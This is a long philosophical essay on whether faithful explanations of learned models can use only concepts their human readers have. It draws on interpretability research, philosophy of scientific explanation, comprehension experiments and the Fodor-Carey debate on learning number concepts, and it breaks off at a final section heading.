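# Whether explanations must use concepts people already have, and the limits this sets on explaining machine learning models

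## The argument and the terms it needs

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained machine learning models produce their outputs. Engineers design the training process but don't specify what the model learns, so researchers have to study the trained model to find out. Most of their explanations use familiar categories such as refusal, bridges or plural nouns. But a model may use different categories, in which case an accurate explanation might need concepts that its human readers lack. It is unclear whether they could understand such an explanation.

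This difficulty already arises in ordinary laboratory work. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic isolated a pattern of activity inside one of its language models, Claude 3 Sonnet, and labelled it "transit infrastructure". Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, report that when the researchers forced the pattern to five times its maximum strength, the model, which had been recommending a walk to the grocery store down the street, recommended a walk across the bridge instead. That effect fits the label. But Ronge and colleagues also quote an earlier admission by Anthropic's researchers that not every pattern their method finds has a clean interpretation. Researchers can record which inputs activate an unnamed pattern, switch it off, turn it up and measure what changes, and may still have no idea what it stands for. Pierucci, Bracale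 Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, treat locating a representation and saying what it means as separate achievements. They propose a programme for studying representations that have no human names, though their examples are hypothetical.

The worry behind the puzzle fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. A person understands an explanation only if she understands the concepts in it.
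2. She understands only concepts that she has or can build from those she has.
3. Some workings of learned models admit a faithful statement only in other concepts.
4. So no faithful explanation of those workings is intelligible to her.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Any faithful explanation of the workings in question contains a concept outside her reach (premise 3). She does not understand that concept (premise 2), so she does not understand the explanation (premise 1). Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that a word changes meaning during the argument. Several of the words can change meaning, beginning with the technical ones.

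### Networks, activations and directions

A neural network is a large arithmetic procedure. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on numbers that earlier layers produced. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. In a large language model this list has thousands of numbers, but an example with three is enough to show what researchers do with it.

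Suppose that a photograph of a striped cat produces the activation h = (2, −1, 3), and that the direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) stands for stripes. To measure how strongly the layer registers stripes, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up:

v · h = (0.6 × 2) + (0 × −1) + (0.8 × 3) = 3.6

A plain cat might produce (−1, 4, 0.5), for which the same sum is −0.2, close to zero. Adding five times v to the first activation turns stripes up. The activation becomes (5, −1, 7) and the reading rises to 8.6. Subtracting 3.6 times v from the original activation switches stripes off by bringing the reading to zero, and the later layers then work from the altered numbers. The first and third neurons both contribute to the stripe direction, so neither is "the stripe neuron", and both may contribute to other directions as well.

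A direction that stands for one concept, like v, is a concept vector. A feature is a property of the input, such as being striped, that the network represents and may use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not have a natural description in human terms. They regard the idea that concepts are straight directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. It fails in others, as in work cited by Pierucci and colleagues where the days of the week lie on a circle.

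Researchers find concept vectors in two main ways. One starts from labelled examples. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes the steps for a concept such as stripes: collect images with and without stripes, run them through the network, store the activations, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups. The concept vector points at right angles to the boundary between them. The label can mislead, since a vector made from pictures of basketballs may represent orange if nothing else in the collection is orange. A more serious limit here is that researchers can only use this method to look for concepts for which someone can supply examples.

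The other way uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. The largest list in Anthropic's 2024 work had around 34 million entries. Lists like these are the source of nameless patterns, because the autoencoder can find a feature that nobody has named. The names are added later, usually by another language model that reads passages on which the feature is active and writes a description.

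On Freiesleben's account, part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and altering it alters the concept's role in the output. A feature can meet the first condition without meeting the second. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scored features separately on what activates them and on how they affect the model's text. Features that scored well only on the first were poor at steering the text, even when they looked relevant to the topic. Even if a feature steers the text well, that does not prove that the model relies on it in normal operation. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examined a feature that distinguishes names a model knows from names it does not. The model answers more accurately about common names than about rare ones. Copying the whole activation from a common-name prompt into a rare-name prompt changed accuracy by 10.6 percentage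 points, while copying only the feature's value changed it by −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. So a nameless pattern is not yet evidence for premise 3. It may represent something no person has thought of, or it may be a by-product of the method that plays no role in the model and represents no concept.

### Four grades of having a concept

Premise 2 depends on what it takes to have a concept. Here, a concept is a way of sorting things that a person or a model can apply to new cases. Having one usually involves an ability. In Freiesleben's example, a child has the concept of addition if she can solve sums she has never seen before. She may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones, so having a concept is a matter of degree. Which concepts people have also depends on the audience and the time, since nobody had the concept of a smartphone a century ago.

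Named concepts, like *umbrella*, are the easiest case. Composable concepts come next. A person has no word for them but can build them from concepts she already has. English has no word for neighbours who return borrowed tools dirtier than they got them, but people readily understand the category on first hearing. Someone who had never heard of mermaids could build the concept from those of a woman and a fish, and Pierucci and colleagues conclude from such cases that novelty alone does not place a concept beyond human understanding. They also mention that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. An English speaker lacks these words but can still build the distinction.

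A learnable concept is one that a person cannot yet express but can gain through examples, practice or teaching. A novice baker cannot tell by touch when dough has been kneaded enough, and nothing her teacher says will enable her to, but after making forty loaves she can. The last kind is unreachable concepts, which no human could gain through any amount of teaching, if any exist. A dog, for example, cannot gain the concept of a mortgage through any training. Nobody could give an example of a concept that humans cannot reach and also understand it. At most, someone could refer to it without understanding it, as researchers identify an unnamed direction in a model by its coordinates.

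Premise 2 as written allows concepts that are already named or can be composed, but excludes those that could be learned, which makes it a far stronger claim than it looks. Let S be the concepts a person has, B(S) everything she can build from them, and L(S) everything she could come to have with teaching as well. Each set contains the one before it. If premise 2 confines her to B(S) permanently, then the baker's forty loaves gave her no concept she could not already have built in her head, and the same is true of every student of every subject. Some philosophers have defended a view of that kind, but it needs a defence. If premise 2 confines her to B(S) only for now, it is plausible, but the conclusion is only that she cannot follow the explanation yet, which is equally true of a first-year student reading a chemistry journal. If it confines her to L(S), it is nearly a truism, but premise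 3 then requires a machine concept outside L(S), which she could not acquire even with teaching. The argument is alarming only if it combines the easy version of premise 3, a machine concept outside B(S), with the conclusion that she can never follow the explanation. Only the first reading of premise 2 supports both, and it depends on the strong claim about learning.

The closest published argument to this one distinguishes these cases. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the concepts a machine has with those its human interpreter has. They allow that some of the concepts only the machine has may become understandable with effort, good explanations or effective translation. They call the rest alien concepts, and think the whole project of interpretability may be flawed if such concepts are present and important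 to the model's computation. They conjecture that few or none of them matter, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for this.

The evidence so far supports the modest form of premise 3 better than the alarming one. Freiesleben points to pictures that people and networks classify differently. For example, adding noise too faint for people to see can make an image classifier label a panda a gibbon. One explanation is that networks rely on properties that people do not use but that predict the right label on new pictures, such as a texture typical of sweaters. He speculates that there are more useful concepts of this kind than concepts people do use. But people may be able to learn concepts they do not use, and he leaves open whether they could understand these. Barez and colleagues observe that most interpretability research looks for concepts people readily understand, so its failure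 to find one that people could not learn is weak evidence that none exist.

### Faithful, intelligible, and merely long

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states how the system produces its output, and intelligible if its intended listener can follow and use it. An intelligible explanation can still be false. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, argues that a good explanation must be faithful, intelligible and effectively communicated, and criticizes current methods for focusing mainly on faithfulness.

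Faithfulness has a weaker form, in which an explanation correctly predicts a system's answers, and a stronger form, in which it also matches the system's steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. Suppose a machine multiplies 8 by 7 through halving and doubling: 8 × 7 becomes 4 × 14, then 2 × 28, then 1 × 56. Someone who says it adds up eight sevens will correctly predict its answer to this and every similar problem but be wrong about every step, so the explanation is only behaviourally faithful. Premise 3 has to mean explanatory faithfulness, because matching only the answers is much easier to do in familiar terms.

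Even so, premise 3 is false if taken literally. The weights of any neural network, together with the instructions for multiplying and adding them, are already a complete and faithful statement of it. Apart from a few simple functions, this statement uses only concepts a schoolchild has, but it is too long to take in, like a telephone directory. The newspaper bridge column line "declarer squeezed West in the majors" is only six words long, but a reader who has never played bridge can't understand it because the concepts are unfamiliar. Paper, patience and a good division into parts help with length, but unfamiliar concepts have to be taught.

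The two obstacles are connected, because a new concept often abbreviates a longer description. A player who knows what a squeeze is can skip a page of card-by-card description. The statement in weights and sums is so long partly because it leaves out the higher-level concepts that would summarise it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly tie understanding to compression, arguing that an explanation should let someone reproduce or predict many observations from something much shorter. Premise 3 therefore needs a qualification: some workings of learned models can be stated faithfully and *briefly enough for her to follow* only in concepts beyond her reach. The same limit applies to composable concepts, since nobody could use one whose shortest definition runs to a million words.

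### Three ways out

One response is to accept a lossy translation, in which the explainer uses only concepts the listener already has and gives up some accuracy. How much loss is tolerable depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that one always interprets a network at some chosen level of precision, and that someone who wants to make crude interventions can settle for less precision than someone who has to guarantee how a model will behave. The danger is that the listener cannot see what the translation left out, which may be the part that matters to her.

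Another response is to teach the listener new concepts, which means rejecting the permanent reading of premise 2. Ayonrinde proposes using a model's own representations to do this, before or during an explanation. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for neologisms, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A new word is not enough to teach a concept, just as hearing the word "squeeze" does not teach someone what a squeeze is in bridge, so this response works only as far as the concepts are composable or learnable.

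The remaining response is to accept the conclusion and do without human understanding, at least of the workings in question. People would then rely on tests of what a model does, or on explanations that machines check and no person follows. Ronge and colleagues lean partly this way. After finding that the effects of turning features up and down varied with the layer, the strength and the context, they recommend that researchers focus less on interpreting internal representations and more on reliably predicting and controlling what a model produces. The listener would then need no concepts for the mechanism, but she would still need concepts to say what the model should and should not do.

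## Feynman's magnets and the demand for something familiar

According to premise 1, a person understands an explanation only if she understands the concepts in it. People can easily confuse this with the stronger claim that an explanation must end in something she already finds familiar. Philosophers of science argued about the stronger claim for much of the twentieth century, and their objections to it help settle how strong premise 1 can reasonably be.

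### Why magnets repel

In the second programme of the BBC television series *Fun to Imagine* (1983), an interviewer asked the physicist Richard Feynman what is going on between two magnets when they push each other apart. Feynman's answer was mostly about what it takes to answer a "why" question. Farnam Street's *Richard Feynman on Why Questions* gives his answer in full.

Feynman imagined an Aunt Minnie who is in hospital because she slipped on the ice and broke her hip. That explanation satisfies most people, but it would not satisfy a visitor from another planet who didn't know why a broken hip should send anyone to hospital. People can also keep asking why. Aunt Minnie slipped because ice is slippery. Feynman suggested that ice is slippery because the pressure of a foot melts a thin layer of it, which happens because water expands when it freezes. Someone could then ask why water expands.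 Every answer relies on assumptions, and a good one relies only on those the questioner will accept.

Feynman had different answers for different listeners. He could tell someone who knew no physics only that magnetic force makes the magnets repel, and that she feels this force. He could tell a student that magnetic and electrical forces are closely related. He gave the interviewer a little of this second answer, pointing out that nobody is disturbed when a chair pushes back against a hand, although electrical repulsion causes that too. The chair's solidity therefore needs explaining as much as the magnets do. The puzzle about magnets is why they repel across a visible gap. Feynman explained that many electrons in iron spin in the same direction, and their small effects add up to a force that a person can feel at a distance.

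Feynman refused to say that magnets attract each other as if rubber bands joined them, because he thought that would be cheating. First, no rubber bands join the magnets, so the comparison would soon get him into trouble. For example, a rubber band pulls harder as it stretches, while two tiny magnets moved twice as far apart attract each other with only about a sixteenth of the force. Second, a curious listener would ask why rubber bands pull back, and he would have to answer in terms of electrical forces, which the rubber bands were supposed to explain. A listener who never asks will not notice this circularity, but the comparison will still lead her to expect the magnets to pull harder as they move apart.

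Feynman ended by saying that he could not explain magnetic force in terms of anything more familiar to the interviewer, because he did not understand it in those terms himself. He had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the theory of electromagnetic forces and understood magnetism as well as anyone did, but he had not reduced it to anything in everyday life. He suggested that the fuller answer was for students of physics, which left open the possibility that the interviewer could come to understand it.

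### Bridgman's definition

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist P. W. Bridgman defined explaining a situation as reducing it to elements so familiar "that we accept them as a matter of course", at which point our curiosity rests. He compared these elements to the axioms of mathematics, and he accepted that an explanation that satisfies one person may not satisfy another. Familiarity in his sense includes some ability to predict. Someone might be satisfied to hear that an angry god caused a thunderstorm, but Bridgman thought a physicist would not be, even if he believed in the god, because he does not know angry gods well enough to predict when their anger will bring on a storm.

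The idea has a precursor in Aristotle, who opened the *Posterior Analytics* by saying that all teaching and all intellectual learning start from knowledge the learner already has. This leaves open where an explanation may end. Aristotle also distinguished what is better known to us, which lies close to perception, from what is better known by nature, which lies furthest from it. He wanted scientific demonstrations to begin from what is better known by nature, so his view does not support the demand that explanations in physics end in something familiar, such as rubber bands.

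Bridgman supported the demand for familiar concepts less than his definition suggests. By 1927 relativity and quantum theory had presented physicists with phenomena in which they could find no familiar elements. He called this an explanatory crisis and thought people had been through many of them, such as when someone first saw a rubbed piece of amber pick up straw. He advised physicists to behave like a kitten whose eyes have just opened and collect experience of the new kind until it became familiar. They could then add the new elements to their list of axioms and go on explaining. He had little sympathy for Lord Kelvin, who said that he could not understand a thing until he had made a mechanical model of it. Bridgman saw no reason why nature should be limited to the elements people happen to find familiar at the start. He also did not promise that his method would always work. In a popular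 article of 1929, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he predicted that physicists who extended their range far enough would find nature "neither understandable nor subject to law".

### Familiar things that need explaining

Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), objected that scientists often explain familiar things by unfamiliar ones. The tides, lightning, the blue of the sky and the likeness between parents and children are all familiar, yet scientists went to great lengths to explain them. Hempel's best example is the darkness of the night sky. In 1826 the astronomer Heinrich Olbers argued that in a static universe, with stars spread in much the same way everywhere and at all times, the sky should be enormously bright in every direction, day and night. The energy reaching the earth's surface would correspond to a temperature of more than 10,000 degrees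 Fahrenheit. Hempel cited the then recent answer that the universe is expanding, which greatly weakens the light from distant stars. Cosmologists now put more weight on the finite age of the universe, but that explanation is also much less familiar than the dark sky.

Hempel also argued that an explanation can be familiar and worthless. Better-educated American soldiers in the Second World War showed fewer psychoneurotic symptoms than less-educated ones, but the opposite would have sounded natural, since intellectuals are supposedly less stable. He also discussed the suggestion that telepathy occurs because human minds, like islands joined under the sea, share a common subconscious. The picture is easy to grasp, but it doesn't help anyone predict when telepathy will occur. Feynman's account of ice may have the same weakness. A reader commenting on another transcript, *[Transcript] Richard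 Feynman on Why Questions*, observed that physicists no longer favour it. The pressure of an ordinary shoe lowers the melting point of ice by only a tiny fraction of a degree. Feynman had hedged with "they say", but most viewers probably found the explanation satisfying.

Hempel's remaining objection was that familiarity varies from person to person, while a scientific explanation should hold for everyone. He compared explanations to mathematical proofs, since an argument may convince a beginner and not a mathematician, but whether it is a proof depends on neither of them. His own model of explanation therefore leaves out the listener. In its basic form, an explanation is a valid argument from particular facts and general laws to the event being explained. He took an example from the philosopher John Dewey, who had washed glasses in hot suds and set them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles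 grew out from under the rims and then shrank back. The hot glass had warmed the cool air inside, which expanded, and then the glass and air both cooled. Given those facts and the laws of gases, the bubbles were to be expected, and Hempel held that the argument lets people understand why they appeared by showing this.

Hempel did not deny that explaining something *to someone* is a different matter. A newspaper had reported on a man whose house went cold whenever he watched television in winter. He only needed to be told that the set stood directly under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. What a listener needs depends on what he already knows, and Hempel left the study of that to psychology. His objections show that an explanation can be scientifically sound without being familiar, which matters for whether it is faithful. But the fact that listeners differ doesn't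 count against premise 1, which concerns whether an explanation is intelligible to a given listener.

### Fewer facts to accept

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Michael Friedman (1974) sought an objective account of understanding. Understanding is a psychological notion, but so is rational belief, he pointed out, and whether some evidence makes a belief rational need not vary from person to person. Hempel's idea that an explanation shows an event was to be expected did not give Friedman the account he wanted, because a falling barometer gives someone good reason to expect a storm without helping her understand why it comes. Familiarity did not give him one either, since people are used to radios and refrigerators but few understand how they work.

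Friedman also rejected a milder view, which he found in the philosopher Michael Scriven, that an explanation must connect the puzzling thing to something the listener already understands. Many explanations in physics end in the behaviour of fundamental particles, which nobody can explain further, and this does not make the explanations worse. Feynman said the same about magnetic force. But a physicist may not understand why electrons behave as they do and still understand what it means to say that they behave that way. Friedman's examples show that she can do without the first kind of understanding, but Premise 1 requires only the second.

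Michael Friedman proposed that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without explanation. For example, gases obey the Boyle-Charles law, which relates their pressure, volume and temperature, and Graham's law, which describes how fast they diffuse. They also have certain heat capacities. People once had to accept these as three separate facts, but the kinetic theory of gases derives all three from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. The same laws account for falling bodies and the orbits of the planets.

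Making this precise is harder than it looks, since anyone can turn four laws into one by writing "and" between them. Friedman's answer was to count only laws that are independently acceptable, meaning roughly that someone could have sufficient grounds for accepting one without thereby having sufficient grounds for accepting the others. For a set of laws Δ, let N(Δ) be the smallest number of laws equivalent to the whole set, where no law in the count divides further into independently acceptable parts. A law S then reduces the set if adding it lowers the count:

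N(Δ ∪ {S}) < N(Δ)

Suppose Δ contains the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, with Kepler's laws counted as one. Then N(Δ) is 4. Adding the laws of mechanics makes these four redundant, because they follow from mechanics, and the count falls to 1 if mechanics counts as a single law. Adding only a sentence that joins the four laws with "and" leaves the count at 4, because that sentence divides into four parts that people could accept separately. In Friedman's basic definition, one law explains another if the second is among the first's independently acceptable consequences and the first reduces the set of those consequences.

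The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that many real explanations draw on several independent laws at once, which Friedman's definition does not allow for. Even if the definition needs repair, it does explain how a strange theory can increase understanding. Friedman said that the basic facts could be as strange as those of quantum mechanics as long as there were fewer of them. But he did not consider whether the person receiving the explanation can understand those facts. If someone who doesn't know what a molecule is hears that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, she can't use that statement to connect the facts she already has about gases.

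### Skill in place of familiarity

The Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt put that person back into the account, most fully in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). He proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing exact calculations. To pass this test for the kinetic theory, a person needs no equations, but does need some skill in thinking of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules. They can then see that heating a gas in a sealed container makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises.

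This skill comes from training, and physicists trained at different times have found different theories intelligible. Christiaan Huygens, one of the ablest physicists of the seventeenth century, could not accept that bodies attract each other across empty space, but physicists who grew up with Newton's theory used the idea without questioning it. In the 1920s many physicists preferred Schrödinger's wave version of quantum mechanics to Heisenberg's earlier matrix version, partly because they already knew how to work with wave equations and few of them had learned matrix algebra. De Regt treats unification, causal stories and visual models as tools, each of which may help people with the skill to use it. On this view, Friedman's unified theory gives understanding only to a community that can reason with it.

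This preserves part of the familiar-concept view. Whether a person can follow an explanation partly depends on what she brings to it, and a theory that serves one audience may be useless to another. But she needs to bring an ability, which she may have acquired recently and which need not resemble anything in everyday life. We can test for this ability by checking whether she can work out roughly what will happen, however comfortable she feels. Because a community could become skilled at using a bad theory, De Regt separately requires that an explanation be consistent and fit the observations. Similarly, faithfulness and intelligibility are separate requirements on explanations of a model.

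### Passages about balloons and laundry

Psychologists have measured how much listeners' comprehension depends on what they already know. John Bransford and Marcia Johnson published the best-known experiments in 1972. In the first, fifty high-school students heard a recorded passage about what could go wrong with some arrangement. The balloons might pop, a closed window might block the sound, the wire might break, or a string on the instrument might snap. Every word is ordinary, but it is very hard to tell what the passage is about. Psychology Rocks' *Washing clothes* (2018), a page for students, reprints part of it.

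The passage makes sense once you see a picture of a man in the street serenading a woman at a high window, with balloons holding a loudspeaker at her level. One group of ten students saw this picture before hearing the passage, and another saw it afterwards. A third group first saw a picture of the same objects arranged differently. The other two groups saw no picture, though one heard the passage twice. All the students rated how well they had understood the passage, from 1 to 7, and wrote down what they could remember. Nail IB's *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension Bransford & Johnson's Study* lists the recall scores, shown here with the ratings.

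| Group | Mean comprehension rating (out of 7) | Mean number of ideas recalled (out of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| No picture, passage heard once | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| No picture, passage heard twice | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Full picture afterwards | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Rearranged picture beforehand | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Full picture beforehand | 6.1 | 8.0 |

Seeing the full picture first roughly doubled recall, and nothing else made much difference. The students who saw the rearranged picture had every relevant object in mind but still did poorly, because they did not know how the objects fitted together.

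Another experiment used a passage about washing clothes that never mentions clothes, so it seems to be about sorting unnamed things into groups. According to InThinking, a site for psychology students, one group learned the topic before listening and another only afterwards, before writing down what they remembered. Two judges scored each summary against a list of 18 ideas. Those who knew the topic in advance recalled an average of 5.8 ideas and rated their comprehension at 4.5. Those who learned it afterwards recalled 2.7 and rated their comprehension at 2.1, no better than the 2.8 and 2.3 of a group that never learned it. This suggests that knowing the topic did more than help people retrieve what they had heard, since learning it just before the recall test didn't help.

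All these people presumably knew about laundry. Bransford and Johnson concluded that prior knowledge helps comprehension only if something activates it, and the results suggest that this has to happen before or during listening. So having the right concepts is not enough for understanding. Labels on a language model's features, such as "transit infrastructure", work in much the same way as the line about washing clothes. They call up a concept the reader already has, and help her very little if she doesn't have it.

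The experiments did not test whether people can learn new concepts, because nobody in them lacked a concept that the passage required. The groups were also small, and the researchers had made the passages obscure on purpose. If anything, the balloon experiment is evidence against requiring explanations to use old and familiar ideas. The students had surely never come across a serenade by airborne loudspeaker, but after a brief look at a picture they could build the idea from parts they knew and use it straight away.

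Premise 1 is false if it requires the concepts in an explanation to be familiar from everyday life, or the listener to know already why the basic facts are as they are. It is still defensible if it requires only that she can use the concepts by the time she follows the explanation, even if she could not when it began. Using them means recognising new cases of them, recalling them when needed and working out roughly what follows. Whether a model could have concepts she can never learn to use then depends on premise 2.

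## How children learn number words, and whether people can gain new concepts

Premise 2 limits a person permanently only if learning can never give her concepts beyond those she could already build. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that learning cannot do this. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey, who studied how young children come to understand number words, gave one of the most detailed replies.

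### Fodor's argument

Fodor held that people think in an inner code, in which concepts work much as words do in a language. In this code, some concepts are primitive and the rest are combinations of primitives.

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what falls under it and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can form hypotheses only from concepts she already has.
3. The correct hypothesis has to express the concept she is supposed to be learning.
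4. So she can learn only concepts that her present stock can already express.

*Fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, retells Fodor's example of someone learning the made-up word "miv". An experimenter shows her some cards, gives her a cookie whenever she correctly picks out a miv card, and has her struck by lightning whenever she gets one wrong. Suppose the miv cards are the red square ones. She may start with the hypothesis that they are the red ones, drop it after some mistakes, and eventually try "red and square". She now knows what "miv" means, but she already had the concepts *red*, *square* and *and*. If she had lacked the concept *red*, no amount of reward would have let her form the right hypothesis. Fodor said that she had settled on a belief but had not acquired a concept.

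Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, compare the conclusion to the fact that no Python program can let Python express something it could not express before. They add that the argument doesn't depend on hypotheses that look like sentences. Training a neural network selects one setting of the weights from those its design permits, and it never enlarges that range.

In 1975 Fodor left open whether combining old concepts into a new one counts as learning. By 1981 he had concluded that this hardly mattered, because so few concepts are combinations. Mathematicians designed *prime number* to have a definition, but attempts to define most everyday concepts in simpler terms had failed. If such concepts are primitive, nobody learns them, and they must be innate. Fodor accepted this even for *carburettor*, though he also wrote that he was not convinced himself. On this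 view, experience can "trigger" an innate concept, making it usable without supplying any evidence about it. In 2008 he went further and called the idea of concept learning "per se confused", a claim that Deigan (2021) disputes in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*. Fodor now thought that people could not learn even a combination such as *green or triangular*, since testing a hypothesis about that concept already requires thinking of things as green or triangular.

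Fodor denied that learning explains why adults can think about carburettors and newborn babies cannot. Someone who needs a new concept to follow an explanation has no reason to care whether she learns it or acquires it some other way, as long as she can use it afterwards. She has more reason to care about his view that human biology fixes the range of concepts she could ever use.

### One fish, two fish, a handful

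Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, rejects the first two steps of Fodor's argument. Some learning involves no hypotheses. Indigo buntings, small birds that migrate by the stars, learn as nestlings which part of the sky lies north. They register the point around which the stars turn, without choosing between candidates for north. Experimenters raised some of them in a planetarium where the sky turned around a different point, and the birds later steered by that point. Rule and Piantadosi doubt that the birds gain a concept, because the birds use what they learn only for steering. But Carey thinks that people gain concepts in a similar way. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time stores what it looks like and forms the concept of *that kind of animal*, which she could not have defined beforehand. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building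 blocks model*, agree that people can learn new primitive concepts, in several ways.

Number words are harder to learn, and Carey made them a central case in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Much of the evidence comes from the Give-N task, which the psychologist Karen Wynn introduced around 1990. An experimenter puts a pile of toy fish in front of a child and asks for one fish, then two, then three. Children just over two can often recite the numbers up to ten, but many hand over one fish when asked for one and a handful when asked for any other number. According to Carey, middle-class American children reach this stage soon after their second birthday. Seven to nine months later they also understand "two", while "three" and "five" still mean roughly "some". They learn "three" next, then "four".

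The next change is different because children work out, at about three and a half, how counting shows how many things there are. They can then give five, six or seven fish as well. This pattern is unlikely to be specific to the task of handing over toys, since Carey reports that a child who understands only "one" and "two" on one test understands only those on the others, such as estimating the size of a set or saying how many things there will be after someone adds one.

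On her account, nothing in a toddler's mind before this can express *exactly seven*. Infants can keep track of up to three objects by holding a separate mental symbol for each. They also have a rough sense of quantity that depends on ratios, so they can tell 10 from 20 but not 10 from 11. Two-year-olds have learned some grammar too, including the difference between "a fish" and "some fish". The rough sense is never exact, and the other two resources don't go past three or four.

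Carey uses the term "bootstrapping" for the process that takes children further. It starts with placeholders, symbols that a child learns before they stand for anything. At first, "one, two, three, four" is like "a, b, c, d" recited while pointing at things. The words get their only meaning from their order and the routine of saying one word for each thing. Separately, and slowly, the child attaches "one", "two" and "three" to small sets by matching them with remembered sets of one, two and three objects. She can then notice that when she counts three fish she finishes on "three", the word she already uses for a set that size, and that adding one fish moves the count one word along the list. From these few cases she concludes that the same holds for the whole list. "Seven" now means the size of a set for which the count ends at "seven", a meaning it gets from its place among the other words.

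Carey supports this with a study of Alex, an African grey parrot whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained for more than thirty years. Alex could say how many things were in sets of up to six and name the written numerals 1 to 6. Pepperberg spent about a year teaching him to name the numerals 7 and 8, without showing him any sets of those sizes. She then taught him that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. The first time anyone showed him seven treats and asked how many there were, he answered "sih-none", his pronunciation of "seven". When asked to pick out sets of seven or eight blocks by their colour, he was right on 11 of 12 trials. His training was equally consistent with "seven" meaning twenty, so he went well beyond the evidence, as children do. Since nobody had told him whether his guesses were right, Carey concludes that he was not confirming a hypothesis. Fodor could still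 answer that Alex could not have guessed that the word meant seven unless he could already represent seven things.

### Whether the child already needs the concept

The same answer is available about children. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, imagine twins called Fran and Jan, who can recite the number words up to "nine" and understand the first three. Both then draw Carey's conclusion, which Rips and colleagues state roughly like this:

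If the word *k* names sets of *n* things, the next word after *k* names sets of *n* + 1 things.

Fran learns ordinary English counting. Jan's parent teaches her that after "nine" comes "none", then "one" again, so she calls ten cookies "none" and both eleven and twenty-one cookies "one". Her word for *n* cookies is the word for the remainder when *n* is divided by 10. Jan never breaks the rule, since each extra cookie moves her on by one word, but her numbers go round in a circle like the hours on a clock. There are only ten of them and none comes first, whereas the natural numbers have a first member and never end. The rule therefore leads to the natural numbers only for a child who already knows how to continue the list without looping back, and that seems to be what bootstrapping was meant to explain. Rips and colleagues deny that this is just the familiar problem that any evidence fits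 many generalisations. When the twins adopt the rule, they know of neither ordinary nor circular numbers, so they are not choosing between them.

Carey concedes part of the criticism. She accepts that a child who has just understood counting doesn't yet have the natural numbers in general, and admits that her earliest writings described this step as giving children their first representations of integers. The child has only a short list of words with exact meanings. Children realise later that there is no highest number, and they don't understand fractions until late in elementary school or beyond. Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth pressed the criticism further in *From numerical concepts to concepts of number* (2008). Carey replied in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations* (2008) that she agreed with much of it, and again described simple counting as representing only a finite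 part of the natural numbers. The twins Fran and Jan agree when counting up to nine cookies, and neither could have counted that many a year earlier.

The philosopher Georges Rey made a more general objection in *Innate and Learned* (2014). He argued that bootstrapping and analogy presuppose the expressive power that Carey uses them to explain. To see that three is one more than two, for example, a child would already need the idea of a next number. Carey answers that the child needs only to take one thing away from a set of two or three, which infants' ways of tracking objects allow. Rey also separates possessing a concept from having it ready for use, and holds that experiments with children show only which concepts are ready for use. Carey thinks possession in this sense is an empty notion, because it would mean that newborns possess every concept they could end up with, including *quark*.

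A computer model that Piantadosi and two colleagues published in 2012 gives Rey's side some support. As Carey describes it, the model starts with concepts for sets of one to four things, the order of the number words and a good deal of logic. It tries more than 11,000 hypotheses about what the words mean. It goes through the same stages as children and arrives at this rule: if there is one thing, answer "one"; otherwise take a thing away, find the word for what remains, and answer with the next word. Given three fish, it takes one away and then another, reaches "one", and works back through "two" to "three". If children learn this way, they build *seven* out of concepts they already have. Carey doubts that toddlers have so much logic or search so many hypotheses, but she grants that nobody yet knows what logic they start with and that Rey could be right.

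Whichever account is correct, a two-year-old cannot follow an explanation that depends on there being exactly seven of something, but two years later she probably can. "Concepts she can build" may therefore include some that will take her years to build. Rule and Piantadosi show how this could work for a mind that can combine only five symbols at a time. Such a mind cannot directly build a concept that takes six primitives. But it can combine three of them and name the result, do the same with the other three, and then express the concept with the two names. A mind with unlimited memory could have combined all six at once, so the names do not expand what can be expressed in principle, but each name an actual person learns brings further concepts within her reach.

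### Davidson, Nagel and the permanent nine-year-olds

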